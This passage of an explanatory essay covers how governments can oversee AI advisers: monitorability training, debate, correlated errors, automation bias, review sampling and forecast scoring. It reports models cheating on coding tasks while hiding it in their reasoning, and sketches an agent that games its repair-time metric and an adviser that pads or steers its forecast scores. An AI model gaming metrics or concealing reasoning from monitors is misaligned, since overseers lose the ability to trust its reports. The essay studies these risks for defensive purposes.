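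Developers can also keep some checks out of training. A model can't learn to satisfy a check that never affects its reward, so the result remains informative. The difficulty is that checks leak. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers use a monitor to find and fix problems, and then train again, the monitor still influences which models survive. Suppose a bad adviser has a 10% chance of passing a secret check, and the city keeps asking for retrained versions until one passes. If ten versions are all equally bad and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

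1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

The city should therefore save some fresh cases for the version it intends to use, and trust a pass on the tenth attempt less than a pass on the first.

Keeping checks out of training does not mean leaving the reasoning to chance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their answers, without showing them any monitor's verdict. For a single answer, the reward is essentially

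log [ P(answer given its own reasoning) / average P(answer given the reasoning from each attempt) ].

If the flood adviser's reasoning makes "build" 90% likely, and the average over all its attempts is 50%, the reward is log 1.8, or 0.59. A paragraph about weighing costs and benefits would leave "build" at 50%, so the reward would be log 1, or zero. This discourages text that would fit any conclusion. The full version of the method also limits how much the meaning of a piece of reasoning can change, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code.

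The researchers applied it to a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide this in its reasoning. The share of cheats that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the catch rate only to 3.9%. Even with the method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheats. The method also doesn't ensure that the reasoning is valid. An adviser could truthfully report a bad reason, such as wanting the barrier because it believes thirty dry years mean a flood is due.

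### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal computation instead of its words. Their methods could in principle detect when a model's stated reasoning looks flawless but omits the real reason, which no reader could detect from the text alone.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that when leading models made hiring decisions with realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, they invited candidates of different races and sexes to interviews at rates that differed by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. The researchers found directions in the models' internal numbers that correspond to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models ran. The gaps typically shrank to less than 1% and never exceeded 2.5%, and the models did their other work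 about as well as before.

The same method might stop a flood adviser from being influenced by how a district votes. Telling the adviser to ignore votes might not be enough, since instructions to be fair stopped working in the hiring study once the cases became realistic. But the researchers knew to look for race and sex, which are easier to locate than, say, a tendency to trust engineers over residents. Removing an influence also doesn't explain the decision that remains. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents this way would require further breakthroughs.

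An auditor also needs access to the network. A city that buys its flood advice over the internet has no such access, and the developer may refuse to grant it. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers let qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, see a model's raw reasoning and relevant details of its design. Inspecting the network's internal numbers would require more access than that, so a city that wants this check would have to write it into the purchase contract.

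## Whether review can keep up with the volume of decisions

Reviewers need time to rerun a decision with one fact changed, check its citations and read a critic's objections, while AI lets an agency produce decisions much faster than before. Review can fall behind because there are too many decisions, because the record of one decision is too long to read, or because the system's analysis is beyond the reviewer's expertise. More staff would help with the first two problems but much less with the third, for example when none of the reviewers understands the flood model behind a decision.

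### Three years or twelve minutes

The EPA took three years to revise its fine-particle limit, which Caputo uses as an example of slow government. That single decision drew 700,000 comments. Reading them all once, at one minute each, would take about 11,700 hours, or more than six years of one person's work.

DOGE's slides listed 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations as ones that "can be deleted", according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE proposed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal. At that rate, reviewing 100,000 regulations would take 20,000 hours, or about a year for 11 people.

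The slides in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which DOGE prepared for the federal housing department, project that lawyers' work on each section of a regulation would fall from 30 hours to 1.2. They would get half an hour to draft the proposal, half an hour to draft the final rule, and 12 minutes to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, or about 0.007 seconds per comment.

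Nobody would read the comments at that speed. Software would sort them into groups of similar arguments, and officials would choose which arguments to include in the final rule. Grouping is sensible when thousands of people send the same letter, but a hydrologist's warning that the agency has the wrong river could be lost in a group called "concerns about data". Ascher and Lewis point out that a federal appeals court has warned agencies against depending on "severely skewed" staff summaries. Agencies could guard against this at little expense by publishing the groups and letting people look up where their comments were put, so the hydrologist would probably notice that hers was in the wrong group.

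The mass repeals that DOGE planned had not happened when Ascher and Lewis wrote. But Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, discusses a report that the Department of Transportation plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer expected a draft to take no more than 20 minutes and reportedly said, "We're flooding the zone." If a careful review takes one person a 40-hour week, one official using Gemini to produce a draft every 20 minutes could keep 120 reviewers busy.

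### How many decisions to check

An agency that makes many similar decisions can check a random sample. If a share p of the decisions is flawed and a reviewer checks n of them, the chance that her sample contains at least one flawed decision is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are flawed, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one flawed decision. That chance is about the same whether the sample comes from 10,000 disability claims or 10 million, so volume alone is no reason to give up on review.

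| What is wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding an example |
|---|---|
| 10% of decisions | 29 |
| 1% of decisions | 299 |
| 0.1% of decisions | 2,995 |
| One decision among 10,000 | 9,500 |

Sampling is nearly useless for finding a single catastrophic decision. If there is one among 10,000, 300 checks will find it only 3% of the time. The figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every flaw she sees. If 1% of decisions are flawed and she recognises 40% of the flaws she sees, her chance of finding at least one in 300 checks falls from 95% to 70%.

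It makes more sense to review the decisions with the most at stake. Suppose a city reviews the 500 decisions that involve the most money or people, and there is an 80% chance that a disastrous one is among them. A competent reviewer would then have up to an 80% chance of catching it, compared with 5% if the 500 were picked at random. The city should still sample the rest, or its AI system might learn to split a large project into small ones that nobody reviews.

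Some decisions are one of a kind, so reviewers cannot check them by sampling. Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence* that the EPA essentially sets one national standard per pollutant, so nobody can validate its answer by counting how often such answers are correct. Reviewers therefore have to examine that decision in full.

### Splitting a long record

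Splitting a long analysis into parts makes each check easier but multiplies the checks. The flood-barrier analysis had six steps. Splitting it into six, and each part into six again until there have been four rounds, produces 1,296 pieces. Someone also has to check that the pieces fit together at every level, which brings the total to

1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 checks.

At 12 minutes each, the 1,555 checks take 311 hours, or about eight weeks. A fifth round would bring the total to 9,331 checks and take most of a year. Checking only a sample is unreliable because one wrong piece can ruin the whole analysis, and checking 300 of the 1,296 pieces would find it only 23% of the time.

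Debate offers a way to avoid most of these checks. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Each model has a reason to search for the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved how little the judge might need to read. One debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation. The other either accepts the calculation or names one step that is wrong. The judge reads which step it is, then checks its result against its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the judge needs at most

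log₂(s) + 3

bits, or yes-or-no facts. A million steps would require about 23.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, a question with a definite answer and a judge who checks the disputed step correctly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed earlier that a constant amount of human judgment can be enough, but it assumes that the models can simulate human judgments very accurately. A judge can look up whether the flood records come from the wrong river, as one debater might claim, but she can't look up whether the analysis undervalues a poor district, even if she has very little to read.

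### Whether critics help weaker judges

In recent experiments, a critic sometimes helped a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defend its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Compared with hearing only the defence, hearing the critic as well raised judges' scores for identifying both right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. It made no clear difference for the other two.

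The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. It had started summarising the argument instead. A busy official could easily do the same with a list of objections to a flood report.

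One critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals, which could lower the cost of review. But five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could verify.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 human participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the general topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The AI judges in this table were not told beforehand what to believe.

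| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The accuracy of people who questioned a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that comparison favors debate, because the researchers had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time and a real adviser would presumably be right more often. Also, 57.6% is not much better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing, so a city with several reviewers should probably collect their verdicts before they meet.

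In an earlier experiment with a more realistic adviser, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

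Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They think part of the gain came from people knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A review they cite of 106 experiments found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone if the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone if they were not. A reviewer who knows less than the system may improve a decision by catching an occasional mistake, or make it worse by overruling good advice.

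### Errors that reviewer and decider share

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a flood adviser and its AI reviewer each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would get past both, but with a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% would.

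In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the activity another way. This weakens the case for choosing a critic from a different developer. In the flood example, such a drop in correlation would reduce shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving the reviewer's error rate would reduce them to 2.9%. A city should therefore give a critic's accuracy priority over its difference from the model it reviews.

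Adding more AI reviewers soon stops helping. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a panel of 21 AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.36. The number of independent votes this is worth is

21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6.

That panel still beat each of its members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a different panel of nine judges was worth just over two independent votes, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all three sets of questions. The problem may grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

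Checking for contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But the check misses cases where both models answer yes to the same false claim and no to its opposite, which is the more likely problem with a wrong flood estimate.

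### People who accept the machine's answer

Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

DOGE's instructions for reviewers made deletion the default. An official who agreed to delete a regulation could select "agree", while one who wanted to keep it had to write three or four sentences explaining why. An official who wanted to delete a regulation that the AI would have kept had to write only one sentence. These requirements would be easy to reverse, so that deleting a regulation took more explanation than keeping it.

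Automation bias is far from universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the general public followed incorrect advice from an AI system 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US military academy 3.9% of the time. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier research and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker where experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Eiermann and Fitzpatrick, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers seldom changed their decisions to match the scores, partly because the tool lacked context. Experienced staff may resist a machine's advice well enough when they have time to think, but they have little chance to do so with twelve minutes and a default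 answer.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is hard to verify, so an agency would learn more from how often its reviewers override the system. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* raised this concern about Spanish police, who may change the risk score a system gives to victims of gender violence.

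Suppose an adviser is wrong in 5% of cases and officials override it in 0.5%. Even if every override is justified, officials catch only one error in ten. But the same override rate would be fine if the adviser were wrong in only 0.5% of cases, so a low rate suggests that review may be failing but doesn't prove it.

A more informative measure is whether people override the system in the right cases. At one child-maltreatment hotline, a glitch caused the software to display some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. An agency could test this deliberately. It could add 50 recommendations that it knows are wrong to the normal workload, count how many its reviewers reject, and withdraw any they accept before those take effect.

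### Can the cost of review grow more slowly?

Caputo thinks AI may let the effort needed to understand and verify government action grow more slowly than the complexity of the action. Courts and the public could use AI to query a huge record with little effort. He concedes that the technology may not develop this way, and that agencies and courts may not implement it well.

The argument that one audit can serve many decisions applies only when the same model makes many decisions. A 2,000-hour audit averages 1.2 minutes per claim over 100,000 disability claims, but 400 hours per decision over five decisions about flood barriers. If the model is replaced, a new audit may also be needed.

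An agency could test whether AI reduces the time people need to check complex records. It could plant known errors in records of different lengths, give reviewers AI tools, and count the human hours they need to find 80% of the errors. These invented results show what would count as evidence for and against Caputo's view.

| Length of record | Hours if he is right | Hours if he is wrong |
|---|---|---|
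| 100 pages | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 pages | 40 | 120 |
| 10,000 pages | 160 | 1,500 |

The share of errors found has to stay fixed, because anyone can cut review time by catching fewer errors. A fall from 30 hours to 1.2, as DOGE promised, would support Caputo only if the lawyers still caught as many mistakes. The planted errors should also include missing options and mismatched assumptions, since almost any tool would do well on a test full of wrong page numbers. The experiments with critics give his view some support, but they measured accuracy on short tasks rather than the hours people spend reviewing long records.

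He could be right that AI makes a given record easier to check, but government could still fall behind because AI also makes records, comments and objections easier to write. If reviewing a page takes half as long but there are three times as many pages, total review time rises by 50%. Agencies could set a page limit, but that would also give them an excuse not to answer the hydrologist.

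## Whether good process leads to good decisions

Process evaluation rests on the premise that decisions meeting the standard are more likely to turn out well than those that do not. If careful flood analyses led to good decisions no more often than careless ones, checking the analyses would waste the engineers' time.

Testing this premise requires many decisions rather than a single barrier. Suppose that analyses that pass a review lead to success 60% of the time and those that fail it 50% of the time. By the formula used earlier to compare two advisers, detecting that difference would take about 300 decisions of each kind. A city will never have that many, but a national government might if it pooled its flood, road and housing projects. It would also have to adjust for wealth, since rich cities can probably afford both better analysts and better builders. Once the standard had been tested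 this way, any city could apply it even to its first barrier.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns people, and it tests whether process accountability improves their judgment, which is slightly different from whether good process leads to good decisions. Process accountability means making people answer for how they reached a judgment, while outcome accountability means making them answer for how it turned out. Even if good process does lead to good decisions, process accountability might not improve judgment, because people may respond by improving their explanations instead of their thinking.

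### Laboratory experiments

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that the early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, for example, people judged the attitudes of others and said how likely their judgments were to be right. Some expected an interview about how they had made their judgments, and others could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those who expected the interview gave better-calibrated probabilities, so when they said 70%, they were right closer to 70% of the time than the others.

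Patil and colleagues point out that participants may also infer from an interview, but not from a cash bonus, that the researchers value their views. The benefit may therefore have come partly from being treated with respect.

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit of process accountability depends on the task. Their participants played marketing managers who predicted how popular phones would be from features such as colour, size and shape, and learned from feedback. In the simple task, each feature added or subtracted a fixed amount. In the complex task, the effect of one feature depended on the others. Across three studies, process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, but had no such advantage in complex ones.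 The researchers think that having to explain a method helps people work out how much each feature counts, which is little use when the features interact.

Flood damage is closer to the complex version, because an extra metre of water does a lot of damage in a crowded district and hardly any in an empty field. But an engineer can write that rule down, whereas the participants had to discover theirs.

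In a doctoral thesis, *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga repeated the simple task with students from the same pool, after one of the original researchers had checked the materials. Process accountability again seemed to help, but the effect was about half as large and quite uncertain. Contrary to what the 1996 study would suggest, it did not make people's confidence better calibrated. Sluga also notes that this field has almost no independent replications, and that a later attempt to repeat one of its best-known findings, on continuing to put money into failing projects, failed.

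Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit from having people explain their judgments, even in a simple task. In their first experiment, 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length. The effect of one feature depended on the others. Participants practiced by judging each of 25 bugs ten times. For 20 of these practice estimates, chosen at random, one group had to explain its estimate well enough for a stranger to reproduce it. When everyone then judged new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 points in that group and 5.5 in a control group that gave no explanations. In a second experiment, with 110 people and features whose effects added up, the errors were 6.2 points in the group that explained its estimates and 5.8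 in the control group.

The researchers did not take these gaps as evidence that explaining does harm. In the first experiment, the test results were between five and six times as likely if the groups did not really differ as if they did. But everyone in both experiments could earn money for accuracy and saw the right answer after each practice round. The study therefore suggests that a duty to explain adds little when people already learn from quick results. It is weaker evidence about flood advisers, which have no such results to learn from.

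Some recent evidence is encouraging. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking experiment on choosing which projects to fund, in which focusing on process led to better decisions than focusing on outcomes.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most laboratory experiments last one session, so they give people little time to learn from results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test. Between August 2014 and June 2015, the 1,850 people in the main experiment could forecast up to 137 political and economic events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They could update their forecasts at any time before a question closed.

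The researchers randomly assigned these people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. All three groups took a 90-minute course in forecasting. A fourth group was not held accountable for either. Half of the process score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful each written explanation was without seeing the probability attached to it.

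The measure of accuracy was the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − x)² + [(1 − p) − (1 − x)]² = 2(p − x)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens gets 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer costs 2.

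The score also rewards honesty. An adviser that believes the chance of a flood is 10% expects its best (lowest) score, 0.18, if it reports 10%. It expects 0.20 if it reports zero and 0.26 if it reports 30%.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to revise a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
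| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The people held accountable for accuracy made more accurate forecasts. For scale, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a 59% probability would score about 0.33, and one who always gave it 63% would score about 0.28. The gap grew during the tournament. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those held accountable for accuracy were ahead on later ones. Averaged over the whole season, the difference between individuals was small, and on another measure of accuracy it was not statistically significant.

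Process accountability did improve the sharing of knowledge. Readers were more likely to revise their own forecasts after reading an explanation by someone who was held accountable for process. About 85% of revisions made the forecast more accurate, and the average improvement was similar whichever group the writer belonged to. An organisation that wants its members to learn from each other might reasonably choose process accountability despite the slightly worse forecasts.

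The unaccountable group scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for a group accountable for accuracy. This difference is less reliable because the unaccountable group got neither training nor feedback, and the researchers say the two groups were not well matched. The lack of training probably matters little, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy scored 0.269, about the same as trained ones.

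The comparison between process and accuracy has problems too. The accuracy group received scores about three times a month, but the process group received them only monthly. A sample feedback letter to the process group also says that they will be judged on accuracy, which is probably a copying error but would have been confusing if the letter was sent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better process standard might have done better, and that the tournament suited learning from results because it had more than 130 questions with clear answers and quick feedback. People planning a flood barrier have no such series of questions to learn from.

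### Whether following the guidelines predicted accuracy

The forecasting course taught ten guidelines, such as finding out how often similar events have happened, reviewing past mistakes and considering who has the power to act. When people made a forecast, they could mark which guidelines they had used, and they marked 1.6 on average.

Forecasters who reported using more guidelines were more accurate, and the relationship was about equally strong in all three groups. That supports the basic premise of process evaluation. But the process group had the strongest incentive to use the guidelines and still made the worst forecasts.

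The small size of the relationship helps to explain this. Each extra guideline per forecast was associated with an improvement of 0.040 on a standardised measure of error, while being in the process group rather than the accuracy group was associated with a loss of 0.098. A process forecaster would have needed about two and a half more guidelines per forecast to make up the difference, which is more than most people used in total. Even that assumes the guidelines caused the improvement. People who use more guidelines may simply be more diligent, in which case making everyone use more would achieve little. Guideline use, accountability and teamwork together explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

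People whose explanations the raters found useful also tended to forecast better, though the correlation was a modest 0.27. However, raters preferred explanations that were longer and applied more guidelines, and these two features accounted for most of the process group's advantage in the ratings. A language model can easily write long explanations that apply many guidelines.

A city should therefore test whether a criterion improves decisions before adopting it. Suppose good flood analyses usually cite more sources than bad ones. Requiring more sources might still not improve the bad ones. To find out, the city could have developers train two copies of an AI adviser, rewarding only one for citing more sources, and compare them on questions whose answers the city knows but the adviser doesn't. If the rewarded copy cites more sources but its flood estimates are no better, the city should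 drop the criterion.

### People and models learn differently

Some of the reasons accountability affects people do not apply to an AI system. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that answering for results causes stress, which makes people think less clearly. This is doubtful even for people, as Sluga found only one study that had measured stress, and in that study accountability for process and for results produced similar levels. Employees may also follow accepted practice because it gives them an excuse if things go wrong. A model has no career to protect, but it can still learn to imitate accepted practice if its overseer approves of it.

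Training also differs from accountability because it changes the model itself, and it may score the model's outputs many thousands of times. A forecaster who has to answer for her process mostly decides how to use skills she already has, and she made at most 137 sets of forecasts in the tournament. A model is therefore more likely than a forecaster to find the weaknesses in a score, whether the score measures process or results. The size of the gap in the tournament is very weak evidence of its size for AI.

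Results can reveal things that nobody knew to include in the guidelines, and this advantage does not depend on human motivation. If a new dam upstream has changed how the river behaves, the adviser may still get credit for using old records under a rubric written before the dam was built. A few years of river levels would show the mistake.

This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that reward hacking can return when an overseer's approval depends on results. Results are a safer basis for reward when the system being judged cannot change them or how they are measured. No forecaster could make North Korea test a missile, so the main way to get a better score was to forecast better. The housing agent, however, could raise its on-time rate without speeding up any repairs, because it had chosen the point from which repair times were measured.

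### Ways to combine process and results

A public body can use results without simply rewarding whatever turned out well.

| Design | What the results affect | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process test comes first, then results count | The system's reward | Results that the system cannot manipulate | Hacks that pass the test |
| The adviser attaches forecasts, which the city later scores | Trust in its estimates | Facts that become known within months | Rare events |
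| Results revise the standard but earn no reward | Later decisions | Many similar projects | Slow, and misleading results can corrupt the standard |
| People decide a random sample of cases without the AI | Whether to keep the system | Large numbers of similar cases | People may be wrong too |

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers give a finance example of the first design. Some firms reward traders for high returns, but only if they stay within risk limits. A trader who makes a lot of money by breaking those limits can lose her job.

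This kind of process test would not stop the housing agent. Its reviewer gave 0.90 to the definition that starts the clock at the tenant's report and 0.80 to the one that starts it later. Both would clear a pass mark of 0.70, so the agent would choose the later start for its better on-time rate. The test would make the problem slightly worse, because the agent would no longer lose 0.10 for choosing the worse definition. A pass mark of 0.85 would block the hack, but the reviewer would have no particular reason to set it that high unless she already suspected a problem.

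The same design would work well for tax reminders, where the results are hard to fake. A panel could reject any threatening or misleading letter before the tax authority tests the rest.

In the tournament, giving process and results equal weight worked fairly well for people. Those held accountable for both made forecasts nearly as accurate as the accuracy group's and shared knowledge nearly as well as the process group. For the housing agent, however, adding the two scores caused the problem.

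### Scoring the forecasts behind the flood barrier

The city can ask its flood adviser to attach forecasts to the recommendation. These forecasts are about facts that will be known long before anyone can judge the barrier, and in this invented example each one gets a Brier score within a year.

| Forecast | Probability given | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest construction bid is under 110 million | 80% | It was | 0.08 |
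| The river passes two metres before spring | 40% | It did not | 0.32 |
| The riverbank can carry the barrier without reinforcement | 90% | It could not | 1.62 |
| The regional government pays part of the cost | 30% | It did not | 0.18 |

The average is 0.55, slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time. Four forecasts are far too few to show that the adviser is unreliable, and one confident mistake accounts for most of the total. But an engineer can investigate that mistake by checking the decision record to find out why the adviser was so sure about the riverbank. Perhaps the adviser relied on a survey from the opposite side of the river, in which case the city should check what else it took from that survey.

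The forecast that matters most, the 10% chance of a flood, is the hardest to score. Treat it as the chance in a single year, and suppose that a rival adviser says 1%. If no flood comes, the careful adviser scores 0.02 and its rival 0.0002, so the rival wins nine years in ten. A flood costs the rival 1.96 and the careful adviser 1.62. On average, the careful adviser does better by only 0.0162 a year. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap in scores, with the same 5% and 80% standards as before, is roughly

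n = [(1.645 + 0.84) × s / d]²,

where d is the average gap between the two scores and s is its standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varies from one forecast to the next. Here d is 0.0162 and s is 0.108, so the city would need about 275 years of data from one river.

More common events are much more informative. Suppose the river passes one metre in half of all months, and the careful adviser puts the chance at 50% while its rival, using records from the wrong river, puts it at 20%. The average gap is now 0.18 and its standard deviation 0.6, so about 70 monthly forecasts would be enough. With gauges on ten rivers, the city could collect 70 in seven months. In practice it would need more, because a wet month raises all the rivers together. These forecasts would expose the rival's use of the wrong records, but not a misjudgment of extreme floods.

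Tetlock and Mellers list several objections to scoring forecasts, and some apply here. A forecast can lead people to prevent what it predicts. If the adviser predicts that water will reach the houses and the city builds a barrier in response, the water never gets there and the forecast looks wrong. A forecast of what will happen without a barrier can never be scored if the city builds one. The city should therefore ask mainly about things its decision does not affect, such as the height of the river upstream.

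Forecasters may also exaggerate a risk on purpose, because missing a disaster is worse than raising a false alarm. In the barrier example, the 2 billion already accounts for how bad a flood would be, so an adviser that raises the probability from 10% to 20% out of caution counts that harm twice and doubles the expected benefit. Scoring the probability separately discourages this.

The most obvious way to cheat is to choose easy questions. An adviser can bring its average close to zero by adding 50 forecasts that the river will not dry up this week. The city should therefore write the questions itself, before it sees the advice.

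Using the scores to train the adviser is riskier than using them to check it. If the adviser also helps run the construction tender, it could improve its score by steering the bids towards its forecast. It is safer to train a separate forecasting model on Brier scores, give it no part in choosing or building anything, and let the adviser cite the model's forecasts as evidence. The overseer would then approve or reject the advice without waiting for results. She should still ask the forecaster about physical facts, such as water levels, rather than about an indicator the adviser has defined.

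### Using results to revise the standard

A public body can also use results to improve the standard without rewarding or punishing anyone for an old decision. Suppose a national flood agency reviews 40 projects and finds that analyses based on less than 30 years of river records usually underestimated flooding. It could then require future advisers to use longer records or explain why they cannot. An adviser that had used 20 years of records would not be penalized, because that met the standard at the time.

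The researchers in the forecasting tournament had already used results in this way, choosing the habits that counted towards the process score because three earlier years of data had linked them to accuracy. The process group's disappointing result shows that a standard based on results can still fail to improve decisions once people have to answer for it, so the agency should check whether the new rule helps.

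This design gives an AI system much less opportunity to hack, because the system is not rewarded for the results of its actions. It does not remove the danger. If housing departments that measure repair time from the inspection report more on-time repairs, an agency that looks only at those reports might recommend the practice to everyone. The hack would then be part of the standard, and every later system would earn approval for following it. Someone should have to explain why a practice works before it becomes a requirement, and the agency should rely on measures that the systems did not define, such as how long tenants say they waited.

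The Harvard note proposed yearly reports on the errors made by agencies' models. These reports would supply some of the necessary data, but they would not show whether people would have made fewer errors.

### Keeping some cases for people

Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose making that comparison through "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency that adopts an AI tool sets aside a random sample of cases for people to decide in the old way. One of their examples is Insight, software that flags possible errors in disability decisions. The Social Security Administration could switch it off for some randomly chosen cases and compare those decisions with the rest.

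Random selection matters because agencies often compare offices that volunteered to use a tool with offices that refused. The volunteers may have better managers, who would have reduced errors even without the tool.

Suppose that officials get 10% of disability claims wrong without an AI tool and 8% wrong with it. By the formula for comparing success rates, the agency would need about 2,500 claims decided with the tool and 2,500 decided without it to detect the difference, a tiny share of the millions it handles. It would also need a panel of experts to judge which decisions were wrong without knowing which had involved the tool. Agreement between decisions made with and without the tool would not be enough to show that they were right, because people and the tool may share a bias about back pain.

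The agency can also use the held-out cases to detect whether a model has become less accurate because the claims have changed, or whether officials approve whatever the model suggests. When the agency cannot inspect a contractor's software, it can use these cases to set a standard the contractor must meet. Deciding them also keeps some officials in practice, so the agency still has people who know how to decide a claim if the tool fails.

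Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses. Officials who have worked with Insight for years may look only for the errors it flags, even when it is switched off, so Engstrom and Ho suggest including people with long experience from before the tool arrived. Officials who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the sample, and those who like the tool may make less effort. If the tool is better than people, the claimants in the sample also get worse decisions. That seems acceptable while nobody knows whether the tool is better, but it becomes harder to defend once there is clear evidence that it is.

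They leave open how large the sample should be, how often to repeat the exercise and who should decide to withdraw a tool that does badly. They also doubt that agencies will volunteer, because agencies would rather advertise successes than look for failures. Congress could require benchmarking, or courts could treat a decision made with an untested tool as arbitrary.

The held-out decisions should not be used as the reward in training, because the model may learn to copy the officials' mistakes. They are more useful as a check that the agency keeps separate, like the other tests that developers keep out of training.

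A city with a single river cannot set aside a random sample, but it could still ask its own engineers to analyse the flood risk before they see the adviser's report. If they put the chance of a flood at 4% and the adviser puts it at 10%, and the barrier is worth building only on the adviser's estimate, the city knows to investigate the chance of a flood before it spends 100 million.
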